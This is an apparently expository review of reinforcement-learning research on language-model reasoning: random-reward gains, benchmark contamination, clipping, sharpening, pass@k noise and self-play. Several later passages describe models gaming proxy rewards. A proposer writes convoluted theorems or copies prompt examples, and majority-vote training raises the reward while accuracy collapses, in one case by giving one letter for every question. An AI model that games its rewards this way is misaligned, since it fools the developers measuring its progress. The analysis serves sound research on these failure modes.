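One explanation for Qwen's gains is that its original training data contained the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any questions. This is strong evidence that Qwen was trained on much of MATH-500.

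Wu and colleagues tested whether random rewards worked by bringing back memorised answers. They generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding the worse answers quickly ruined the model. They conclude that contamination explains the MATH-500 result. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 problems in ways other than being new. For instance, writing Python without running it might help much more with a geometry problem than with a long chain of fractions.

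Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory retrieval inside the model. During training with rewards for wrong answers, Qwen became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the full text, including the questions. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. Yan and colleagues also copied internal activity from the trained Qwen into the original one, and traced the recovered answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in the circuit they identified.

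These interventions show that the circuit matters for the answers. The evidence that the circuit retrieves memories is weaker, because Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That definition would also include questions the model used to fail because of formatting mistakes. On LiveMathBench, where memory can't help, they found a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest that better formatting, or ability the model already had, might explain the gain.

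Formatting explains some of the gain on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much better without the chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The original model had never trained with the template, so testing with it gave a low starting score, and much of the apparent gain from RL only brought the score back to what the original model achieved without the template. Shao and colleagues found that even adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if RL has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt, since changing the prompt requires no training.

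### The clipping rule

Another explanation involves *clipping*, which GRPO uses to stop the model from changing too much at once. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one and limits the update when the ratio leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. Random rewards push the ratio up and down equally within this range, but outside it, clipping removes the pushes that would move the ratio further out and keeps the ones that would bring it back.

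Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 can leave the clipping range by falling below 0.4 or rising above 0.6. A token at 0.85 can leave only at the bottom, because the upper limit is 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Below the range, the remaining pushes are upward. On average, clipping therefore makes likely tokens even more likely, which could strengthen an existing habit such as writing code.

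When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, the use of code no longer rose as before and accuracy didn't reliably improve. However, the runs without clipping were very unstable, and a few reached high scores anyway. They still gave clipping as the explanation in their February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. They repeated the Qwen experiment several times with similar settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with it sometimes got worse. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. That calculation is less persuasive than the runs, because the larger part averages out to zero under random rewards, so the smaller correction can matter more if it always pushes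 in the same direction.

Results from Mao and colleagues also support Chen and colleagues. In one set of 30 random-reward runs, no token left the clipping range, yet five runs gained more than 10 points, so improvement doesn't require clipping. Clipping does affect the model's entropy, which fell with clipping and rose without it in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but accuracy could improve in both cases.

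Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong. If n answers in a group of 16 are correct, true rewards would give those answers a total of n(16 − n)/16 units, measured relative to the group's average. This is 4 units when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Random rewards give the correct answers zero on average, however strong the model is, so they lose this whole amount. The formula shows why a strong model has less to lose, but not why it should gain. It also gives 1.75 for a weak model with only 2 correct answers.

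Their experiments are more informative than the formula. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training broke down. This result shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

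### The same answers given to two models

Mao and colleagues avoided memorised answers by generating their own arithmetic word problems. They used two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2 7B, whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. The first came from the end of the main training on web text, and the second from 5 billion tokens later, early in a stage that uses more selective data, including school mathematics problems.

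Each checkpoint wrote answers to the same questions, and a coin toss decided every reward. Mao and colleagues then trained fresh copies of both checkpoints on each set of answers, with identical rewards, and repeated this 16 times.

| Wrote the answers | Trained on them | Accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
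| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

Within each pair of rows with the same author, the answers and rewards are identical, so any systematic difference must come from the model that trained on them. Mao and colleagues call this a difference in *reachability*, meaning how far and how readily a model can improve from its current state under fixed training limits. They define it as the highest average score that any permitted training method could achieve, so the average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on the possible improvement.

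The later checkpoint clearly changed more, but the evidence that it improved more is weaker. Of six statistical tests planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it measured the size of the change regardless of direction. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, nine of the 16 runs ended below their starting score, but the average rose because a few runs did extremely well.

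The scoring also affected the result. The checkpoints sometimes answered a question and then made up another one, and the scoring program could take its number from the second instead of the first. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, above the later one's 14.5%. The original scoring had therefore greatly understated the earlier checkpoint's ability. With this change, training still affected the two checkpoints differently, making the earlier one worse on average and the later one better.

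### What the prompt contributes

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues changed the training questions but always tested on real arithmetic problems. They used random rewards throughout and started from a later OLMo-2 checkpoint, which scored 20.5% before this training.

| Training prompts | Runs | Average final score | Best run | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
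| Arithmetic problems with a maths instruction | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Unrelated questions with the same instruction | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the same instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

When random tokens replaced the question, the model had no problem to solve, but a few runs still improved enormously if the prompt told the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning. Without that instruction, all the runs stayed close to the starting score. The instruction presumably led the model to write something like a mathematical solution, and the random updates could then make that kind of writing either more or less common.

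Runs with the instruction and random tokens finished an average of 3 points below the starting score. Removing the instruction eliminated both the big improvements and the collapses. The prompts without the instruction also excluded digits and words such as "solve", so the instruction may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Best runs and average runs

Such wide variation makes it easy to exaggerate the effect of random rewards. Mao and colleagues gave eight random-reward runs to each of 12 checkpoints from OLMo-2's second training stage. The average score rose from 18.5% to 22% over all 96 runs, but the final average is 56% if only the best run for each checkpoint is counted. Thirty-five runs reached 50% at some scheduled test, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. When the grader also required the requested answer format, all 15 scored below 50%, and most scored zero.

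Choosing the best run also undermines the placebo. The coin tosses contain no information about the answers, but identifying the best run requires the answer key. Mao and colleagues prove that picking one run out of eight conveys at most three bits of information, but even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one. A fair comparison therefore uses the average of all the runs, including the failures.

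### Comparing with the placebo

A model's gain over its starting point can come partly from learning the answer format, recalling memorised answers, strengthening an old habit or having a lucky run. Subtracting the gain from a placebo run, in which rewards are random, leaves the effect of basing rewards on correctness.

For Qwen on MATH-500, true rewards added 29.1 points and random rewards added 21.4, a difference of 7.7. For the OLMo-2 checkpoint at the end of its main training, the average gains were 79.5 and 4.3 points, a difference of about 75. Only about a quarter of Qwen's gain therefore depended on the rewards being correct, compared with nearly all of OLMo-2's. A researcher who measured only the gain from true rewards could not detect this difference between the models.

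The 7.7-point gap between true and random rewards may leave out some of what the answer key could teach Qwen. True rewards might also have fixed the model's formatting and encouraged it to write code, but random rewards achieved some of this on their own, so the subtraction removes that part. The gap also doesn't show whether true rewards created new ability or just made the model use its existing ability more reliably. Researchers investigate that question by giving a model many attempts at each problem (pass@k).

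The placebo also has to match the real treatment in everything except the information. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, the random-reward runs had a small extra term in the training loss that the true-reward runs lacked. Random rewards also generally cause more updates. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, all 16 answers in a group will be correct about 44% of the time, and true rewards then produce no update because no answer beats the group's average. Coin tosses almost never give all 16 answers the same reward, so the model keeps changing. Shuffling each group's true rewards among its answers would be a closer match. Each group would keep the same number of rewards, and groups with no update under true rewards would still have none, but the rewards would no longer indicate which answers were right.

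## Telling new ability from ability the model already had

Comparing a trained model with a placebo shows how much of its improvement depended on the reward, but not whether the model can do something new or has only become more reliable at something it could already do sometimes. To find out, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training, and look for problems that only the trained model solves. This means counting very rare successes, and the count can change a lot between two tests of the same untrained model.

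### What sharpening means

Training a model on its own output, with no outside feedback, can't add information, yet it often improves the model's answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this by noting that checking a solution is often easier than writing one, as with a sudoku. A model can easily compute the probability it assigns to a finished solution, but finding its most probable solution may mean searching a huge number of candidates. Training can make such solutions easy to sample, which Huang and colleagues call *sharpening*.

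To define it, they score outputs with a *self-reward* that comes from the model alone. In the case they analyse, the self-reward of output y is log π(y | x). Let y\*(x) be the model's most probable complete output for prompt x. A trained model π̂ is *(ε, δ)-sharpened* if

P[ π̂(y\*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the outer probability is over prompts. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, for example, the trained model gives the original model's favourite output a probability of at least 80% on at least 90% of prompts.

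The definition of sharpening doesn't require outputs to be correct, so sharpening improves accuracy only if the model's most probable outputs also tend to be right. The number of samples needed also depends on the original model. If the most probable output has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 1,000 samples on average to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample outputs and read their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to the reciprocal of this probability, averaged over prompts.

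Partial sharpening has a simple form. If reinforcement learning maximises the self-reward minus the usual penalty of β times the divergence from the original model, the ideal result is

π_α(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^α, with α = 1 + 1/β.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that the resulting gain in accuracy depends on the covariance between correctness and self-reward. The same rule governs filtering, and here the filter is the model's own confidence.

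### Why pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging this over problems gives pass@k.

Suppose half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 60% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones on average. Each problem has one right solution and one wrong one, and the model has the same chance of solving each problem within a group. Sharpening with α = 4 raises each solution's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to 1. This increases the probability of the right solution from 60% to 83.5% on easy problems, but reduces it from 5% to about 1 in 130,000 on hard ones, where the wrong solution was already more likely.

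| Attempts per problem | Original model solves | Sharpened model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 41.8% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 70.1% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The sharpened model is better for a user who asks once but worse for one who can check a hundred answers. Sharpening is therefore a natural explanation when pass@1 rises and pass@100 falls.

But pass@k measures variety as well as ability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that guessed at random would have a pass@32 of 99.99%, and would beat a capable model that repeats the same wrong letter. A language model also gives almost every text some probability, so with enough attempts it would solve nearly any problem. "Ability the model already had" can therefore only mean ability that shows up within a stated number of attempts.

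### The dispute over reinforcement learning

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning with an answer key mostly sharpened abilities the model already had, although the answer key brings in outside information and could in principle teach it more. They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models did better when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

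Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On grade-school word problems, the original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved. On AIME 2024, a US math competition, the figure was 5 out of 6, leaving aside one unclear case. Programming showed the same pattern, and a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests there. The researchers also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original's. This helped a little, but the trained model still fell behind, so a simple change in temperature doesn't explain the loss.

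Rewarding correct answers can make some of them disappear. One plausible reason is that the model seldom gets a reward on hard problems. If it solves a problem 5% of the time and gets eight attempts, all eight fail 66% of the time, and under GRPO the model then learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep strengthening whatever works on those problems.

Tomihari and Sato cite an opposite result from Liu and colleagues in 2025, who found that a model given prolonged reinforcement learning beat the original even when both had many attempts. The two findings needn't conflict. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets eight attempts each time the problem comes up, it has an 8% chance of having found a solution after ten visits and a 98% chance after 500. Once it has found one, the reward can make that solution common. A short run would therefore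 lose problems that a long run could gain. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result, and found that raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly.

Another way to reach hard problems is to give the model guidance from a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond a model's limit, provides guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the teacher provided new reasoning, the result doesn't show that the reward alone would have extended what the models could do.

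### An untrained model that seems to learn

All these comparisons need a reliable way to tell which problems a model couldn't solve before training. The standard measure counts a problem as newly acquired if the model goes from no successes to at least one. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this measure on a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, which received no training between two identical evaluations. In each evaluation, the model attempted 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, 128 times each. It never solved 25 of the problems in the first evaluation, but it solved 7 of those 25 in the second. The standard measure would therefore count 28% of the initially unsolved problems as newly acquired, even though the model had learned nothing.

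Each of the seven was solved once in 128 attempts. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts in one evaluation and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next. Zero successes in 128 attempts rules out only success rates above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

Testing with a single answer per problem is no more reliable, even when the model always picks its most likely next token. On 200 problems from MATH-500, the frozen model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine and gain it for six. Most of these apparent changes came from the server processing many requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic. In a separate test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed when 64 requests ran at once, and 4 changed when requests ran one at a time.

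Requiring at least two successes would have eliminated all seven false gains on AIME, but the rule does not reliably prevent them. Each training run in the study began with a fresh evaluation of the untrained model, which gave Xu and colleagues eleven evaluations and 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Across those pairs, the two-success rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as gains, even though no training had taken place. One self-training run scored 4.8% on this measure, which is below the average for no training, though it would look like a small success against a null of zero.

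Calculating the false-gain rate from the pooled success rates gives 4.4%, which is also too low because it assumes the model has no chance of solving problems it never solved in the evaluations, when the chance may just be small. Measuring the rate takes more repeated evaluations than most studies have. With only four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimate could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used.

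### Testing each problem against a pooled baseline

Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a separate statistical test for each problem. They pooled the untrained model's eleven evaluations, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and compared them with the trained model's 128 attempts using Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability that so many of the successes would fall in the trained group if training had made no difference.

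Suppose that the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts and the trained model solved it twice in 128. The trained model made 128 of the 1,536 attempts, so the chance that both successes would land among them is

(128/1,536) × (127/1,535) ≈ 0.007.

With one success, the chance is 0.083, which is weak evidence. With one baseline evaluation instead of eleven, the trained model would need seven successes to count.

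Testing 60 problems produces some false alarms, so the researchers also applied a standard correction that aims to keep them to about 5% of detections. To check the whole procedure, they treated each evaluation of the untrained model in turn as if it came from a trained model. None of the 660 tests showed a gain.

### Self-training and distillation on equal terms

Xu and colleagues used a reliable test to compare several kinds of training. Each ran for three rounds with LoRA, using 256 problems per round from the same source, none of which were in the test. The table shows how many AIME problems the model got better at solving, grouped by how often it had solved them in 1,408 attempts before training.

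| Who wrote the solutions | What selected them | Change in accuracy (points) | Never solved before (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12 problems) | Solved more often (38 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Majority vote, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| The model itself | Majority vote as an RL reward, one run | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| The model itself | Answer key, one run | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
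| gpt-oss-120b, a larger model | Answer key, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |
| No training | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 22 problems that the model solved at most five times before training, distillation from the larger model improved 8 to 11 per run, while self-training improved 0 to 2. Distillation also raised overall accuracy much more, so these gains might only have reflected a larger improvement on all problems. But in a regression, after accounting for each method's general improvement, distillation still multiplied the odds of solving the rarely solved problems by nearly seven compared with self-training on correct answers.

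The comparison between the two methods that used the answer key is the most useful for attribution. They used the same problems and the same filter, and differed mainly in which model wrote the solutions. The answer key alone helped little on the rarely solved problems, so most of the difference must come from the larger model's text.

However, that text may not have given the model new mathematical knowledge. The larger model wrote long solutions, and its student began to do the same. Qwen3-8B was built with a mode for long reasoning, so distillation may partly have prompted it to use an ability it already had. Training it on its own long solutions would help to test this.

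The ten problems that the untrained model never solved are the best candidates for new ability, but the evidence on them is much weaker. Five improved in at least one distillation run and two in at least one run of any self-training method, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Self-training did not appear to raise the success rate on any of them much, since the test would probably have detected a rate above 2.4%. But the study covered one model and about 270 training steps, so longer training might produce larger gains.

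### What training destroyed

Self-training also made the model worse at some problems it had previously solved. Among 1,163 problems of middling difficulty, Xu and colleagues counted a problem as lost if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts before training and in roughly 41% or fewer afterward. When trained on answers that matched the key, the model gained 149 problems and lost 106, while average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. With majority-vote training, it gained 145 and lost 88. The frozen control typically gained 10 and lost 8. More than half of the losses were larger than the biggest change that any problem showed in 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself.

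After distillation, the model appeared to lose the ability to solve 177 problems, but its longer answers often ran into the 2,048-token limit. The share of unfinished answers, which count as wrong, rose from 16.5% to as much as 65.3%, so Xu and colleagues set these losses aside. Among finished answers, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. That figure has the selection problem Heckman described, because the model probably finishes more often on problems that are easy for it. So neither the 177 problems nor the accuracy on finished answers shows how much ability the model lost.

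### Results that claim more than sharpening

Karan, Chen and Du (*Finetuning with Sampling*, 2026) report that their method teaches models things that sharpening could not. They start from an expert's solution and repeatedly have the model rewrite part of it while it can see the expert's version. A rule then accepts or rejects each rewrite, favouring those the model would be likely to produce without seeing the expert's version. They call this *projection sampling*, and fine-tune the model on the results.

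If the rewriting went on forever, it would produce exactly the target distribution of rejection sampling, which is the model's own distribution restricted to acceptable solutions. The expert solution helps find solutions that the model would almost never reach alone. Real runs stop after a limited number of rewrites, so some of the expert's reasoning and style probably remains.

On chemistry questions, the fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Instruct stayed ahead of the original up to very large k. Some problems went from no successes to success rates of 67.2% and 53.1%. The original model was evaluated only once, but noise is very unlikely to produce jumps that large. However, part of the test is multiple choice, where a score of zero may mean only that the original model kept choosing the same wrong letter. The expert solutions came from GPT-5, so the result fits the *Phantom Gains* finding that a stronger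 model's text can add abilities that self-training doesn't.

Wu and Raghunathan also used outside solutions in training in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026). They trained a model to find errors in attempted solutions by having it imitate a copy of itself that could see a reference solution. They then tested it on science problems chosen because Qwen3-8B had never solved them. The untrained model solved 1.5% when it tried again, so the baseline is above zero even on these problems. With repeated revision, it solved 2.1% using an untrained checker and 21.0% using the trained one. This gain is far larger than the noise, but the reference solutions can explain it.

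*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) describes the most direct challenge to the sharpening account, a method that uses neither a teacher nor an answer key in training. A model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the method picks the most confident of those that reach the most common answer. A frozen copy of the model reads that solution, and the trained model learns to match the copy's next-token probabilities without seeing the solution. The only outside inputs were the questions and a separate set of problems used to choose the learning rate.

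After Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was trained on the test questions without their answers, its average accuracy on AMC, another US mathematics competition, rose from 66.0% to 76.5%. Its pass@32 rose from 85.5% to 90.4% on AMC, from 56.7% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a net gain of 12 problems out of 143 across the three tests. Majority votes also became more accurate. Gkountouras and colleagues argue that sharpening can't systematically solve problems for which no sample is correct, or turn a wrong majority into a right one.

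Sharpening cannot correct a wrong majority vote if it means making each problem's most common *answer* more common, but it can under Huang and colleagues' definition, which concerns complete solutions. Suppose the right answer has one solution with a probability of 20%, while the wrong answer has 40 different solutions with a probability of 2% each. The wrong answer wins the majority vote 80 to 20. Sharpening with α = 4 gives the right solution a probability of 99.6%, because each wrong solution was much less likely than the right one. A corrected majority is therefore compatible with sharpening, as is success on a problem that the model previously solved too rarely for a correct solution to appear in 32 attempts.

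Gkountouras and colleagues measured part of the null. When the frozen copy read a meaningless placeholder instead of a solution, accuracy on AMC only rose from 66.0% to 66.6%, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the average gain. The trained model also stayed ahead at every k on a fresh set of 64 attempts per problem. They also emphasise a 33.3-point rise in pass@32 on the AMC problems that the original model had never solved, but that is 4 problems out of 12, and the frozen model in *Phantom Gains* scored 7 out of 25 on a similar measure without any training. The net gain of 12 problems is better evidence, because noise should produce about as many losses as gains.

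Answer length may also matter, because every answer was limited to 4,608 tokens and training that merely made answers shorter would let more of them finish. On AIME 2024, the original model's majority vote was right on every problem that it solved at least once in 32 attempts. That is surprising for hard problems, where occasional lucky successes are normal, but it could happen if most attempts hit the token limit and left few answers to vote on.

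The result doesn't necessarily contradict *Phantom Gains*, whose self-training runs mostly fine-tuned models on selected solutions. When Gkountouras and colleagues fine-tuned on their consensus solutions, accuracy on AMC rose by only 1.4 points, compared with 10.5 for the full method. Matching probabilities at every token may extract more from what the model already contains. Ten more evaluations of the untrained model on the 143 problems would provide a pooled baseline for testing which gains are real, and would require about 46,000 short answers.

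## Self-play and tasks the model writes for itself

In most of the loops described so far, people supplied the problems and the model supplied only the solutions. In self-play, the model also supplies the tasks, or an opponent to practise against. Developers can then generate as much training material as they want, but a model's scores on its own tasks can rise without the model getting better. How well those scores measure improvement depends on which parts of the loop lie outside the model.

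### Board games

Self-play began with games. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Arthur Samuel's work on draughts in 1959 and Gerald Tesauro's on backgammon in the 1990s, in which programs played against themselves. *R-Diverse* (2026) credits AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, with making the method popular.

AlphaZero starts with random play and learns from games against itself. In each position, a search guided by a neural network looks ahead, and the network then learns to predict the search's preferred moves and the final result. Because AlphaZero plays both sides, its policy determines which positions the network learns from. But the rules of the game determine who won, and the policy can't change them. If AlphaZero overrates a sacrifice, the copy on the other side can take the piece and win, and that loss enters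 the training data.

Self-play corrects only the mistakes that come up in play and that the opponent punishes. Both sides use the same network, so if the network misjudges an unusual opening, neither side may ever play that opening, and the games will contain no sign of the weakness.

Language-model versions of self-play differ in how much comes from outside the model. The table separates the task, the reference answer and each attempt's score.

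| Loop | Task | Reference answer | Mark | Errors the loop can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | Positions from the model's own play | None needed | The rules | Weaknesses that neither side exploits |
| Program puzzles | The model | Running the program | Comparison with the program's real behaviour | Pointless or repetitive tasks |
| Majority vote on given problems | People | The model's most common answer | Agreement with that answer | Popular wrong answers |
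| Majority vote on self-written problems | The model | The model's most common answer | Agreement with that answer | Popular wrong answers and flawed questions |
| Questions about documents | The model, from a text it is given | The model, reading the same text | Usually none | Wrong answers and passages that no question covers |

### Tasks checked by running code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model in two roles. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees part of this material and works out the rest. For example, it may be given the program and the input and have to predict the output. Python then checks the answer.

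The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver's attempts all succeed or all fail, and otherwise 1 − s, where s is the share that succeed. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.125 for a task solved seven times, so its reward is highest for tasks the solver can barely solve.

Two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, trained only on these code tasks, gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests. But Qwen models can also improve at mathematics when trained with random rewards, so without a shuffled-reward control these figures don't show how much Python's checks contributed.

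Python guarantees that the reference output is right, but not that the task is worth solving. Bailey and colleagues met this problem in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove, and had a copy of the model write an easier, related theorem for each one still unsolved. When the copy's reward depended only on difficulty, it increasingly wrote convoluted theorems, over 80% of which had conclusions joined by "or". Every proof was valid, but practising on these theorems did little to help the model prove the original ones.

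Adding another copy of the model to score relevance and clarity prevented the drift. The researchers wrote that copy's instructions after reading the problems generated in a long trial run and noting their flaws, so the process included some human judgement. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a different failure in Lean, in which the proposer learned to copy the example problems in its prompt.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the smaller model because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem by then. It is more useful to compare self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems, and self-play's estimated ceiling was 7% higher.

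### Checking tasks and marking answers

A program can help by rejecting bad tasks and by marking answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied these separately. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote Python programs and predicted their output. In some runs, only programs that ran and gave the same output twice could enter the training data. The solver's reward was either 1 for the correct output or the share of its 16 answers that agreed with each other. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language where every valid program has exactly one whole-number output.

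| Bad programs removed | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Yes | Correct output | 71% | 61% |
| Yes | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| No | Correct output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| No | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

In Python, when the solver was rewarded for agreement without the filter, its answers agreed almost perfectly within about 200 steps, but almost none were correct. With the filter, rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding matches to the correct outputs. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore didn't depend on marking answers correctly, although the filter does provide outside information.

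Comparing the simple language with Python separates two causes of collapse. Rewarding agreement without a filter failed in both languages, so that reward must have a problem of its own. Rewarding correct outputs without a filter failed only in Python, where a program's output can depend on things like the order in which Python happens to print a set.

Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward can keep training stable without the filter, but the reward they chose for the proposer may have made training less stable. They set it to 1 − s even when s is zero, so the highest reward goes to tasks that the solver never gets right, including broken ones. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such tasks.

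### When the majority is wrong

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on human-written problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this does to the most common answer. Let p be its share, and let β be the usual penalty for moving away from the current model. The ideal update gives it a new share of

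p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The odds of the winning answer rise by a factor of e^(1/β) and the probabilities of all the other answers shrink in proportion, though real updates make only part of this change.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 25%. The popular wrong answer wins the vote. If each round doubles that answer's odds, the shares change as follows.

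| Round | Popular wrong answer (also the average reward) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 30% |
| 1 | 62% | 21% |
| 2 | 77% | 13% |
| 3 | 87% | 7% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |

The average reward more than doubles while accuracy falls to almost zero. The reward would rise in exactly the same way on a problem where the most common answer is right, so a developer watching the reward couldn't tell the two cases apart.

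With only a few votes, the right answer would sometimes win the first round by chance. Its share would then rise to 46% and the popular wrong answer's would fall to 35%, so later votes would probably favour the right answer. The model could therefore learn the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, even with the same problems and settings.

In an extreme case from *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter each. Training it to agree with itself mostly led it to give the same letter for every question, which produces perfect agreement. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that checking answers with a tool can overturn a common wrong answer, because the score no longer depends only on the model.

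### What majority-vote training does in practice

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority vote and once with rewards based on the answer key. The two runs did about equally well at first, but in the majority-vote run, accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had already reported similar early success, after which training favored consistency over correctness. Tuning delayed the decline, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

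Within 600 steps, the model collapsed in all three runs with 512 training problems and in none of the three with 32. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere.

They then picked 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps the labels were never right, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 went up, so correct labels can't explain the gain. *TTRL* reports that a trained model can beat the majority vote that supplied its labels, but this may not show learning beyond the labels. If wrong labels can also raise test scores, some of the improvement may have nothing to do with what the labels say.

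### When the model writes the problems too

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the human problems as well. They start with two copies of a model. The first writes mathematics questions, and the second answers each one ten times. If a share a of the answers match the most common one, the question earns

1 − 2|a − ½|,

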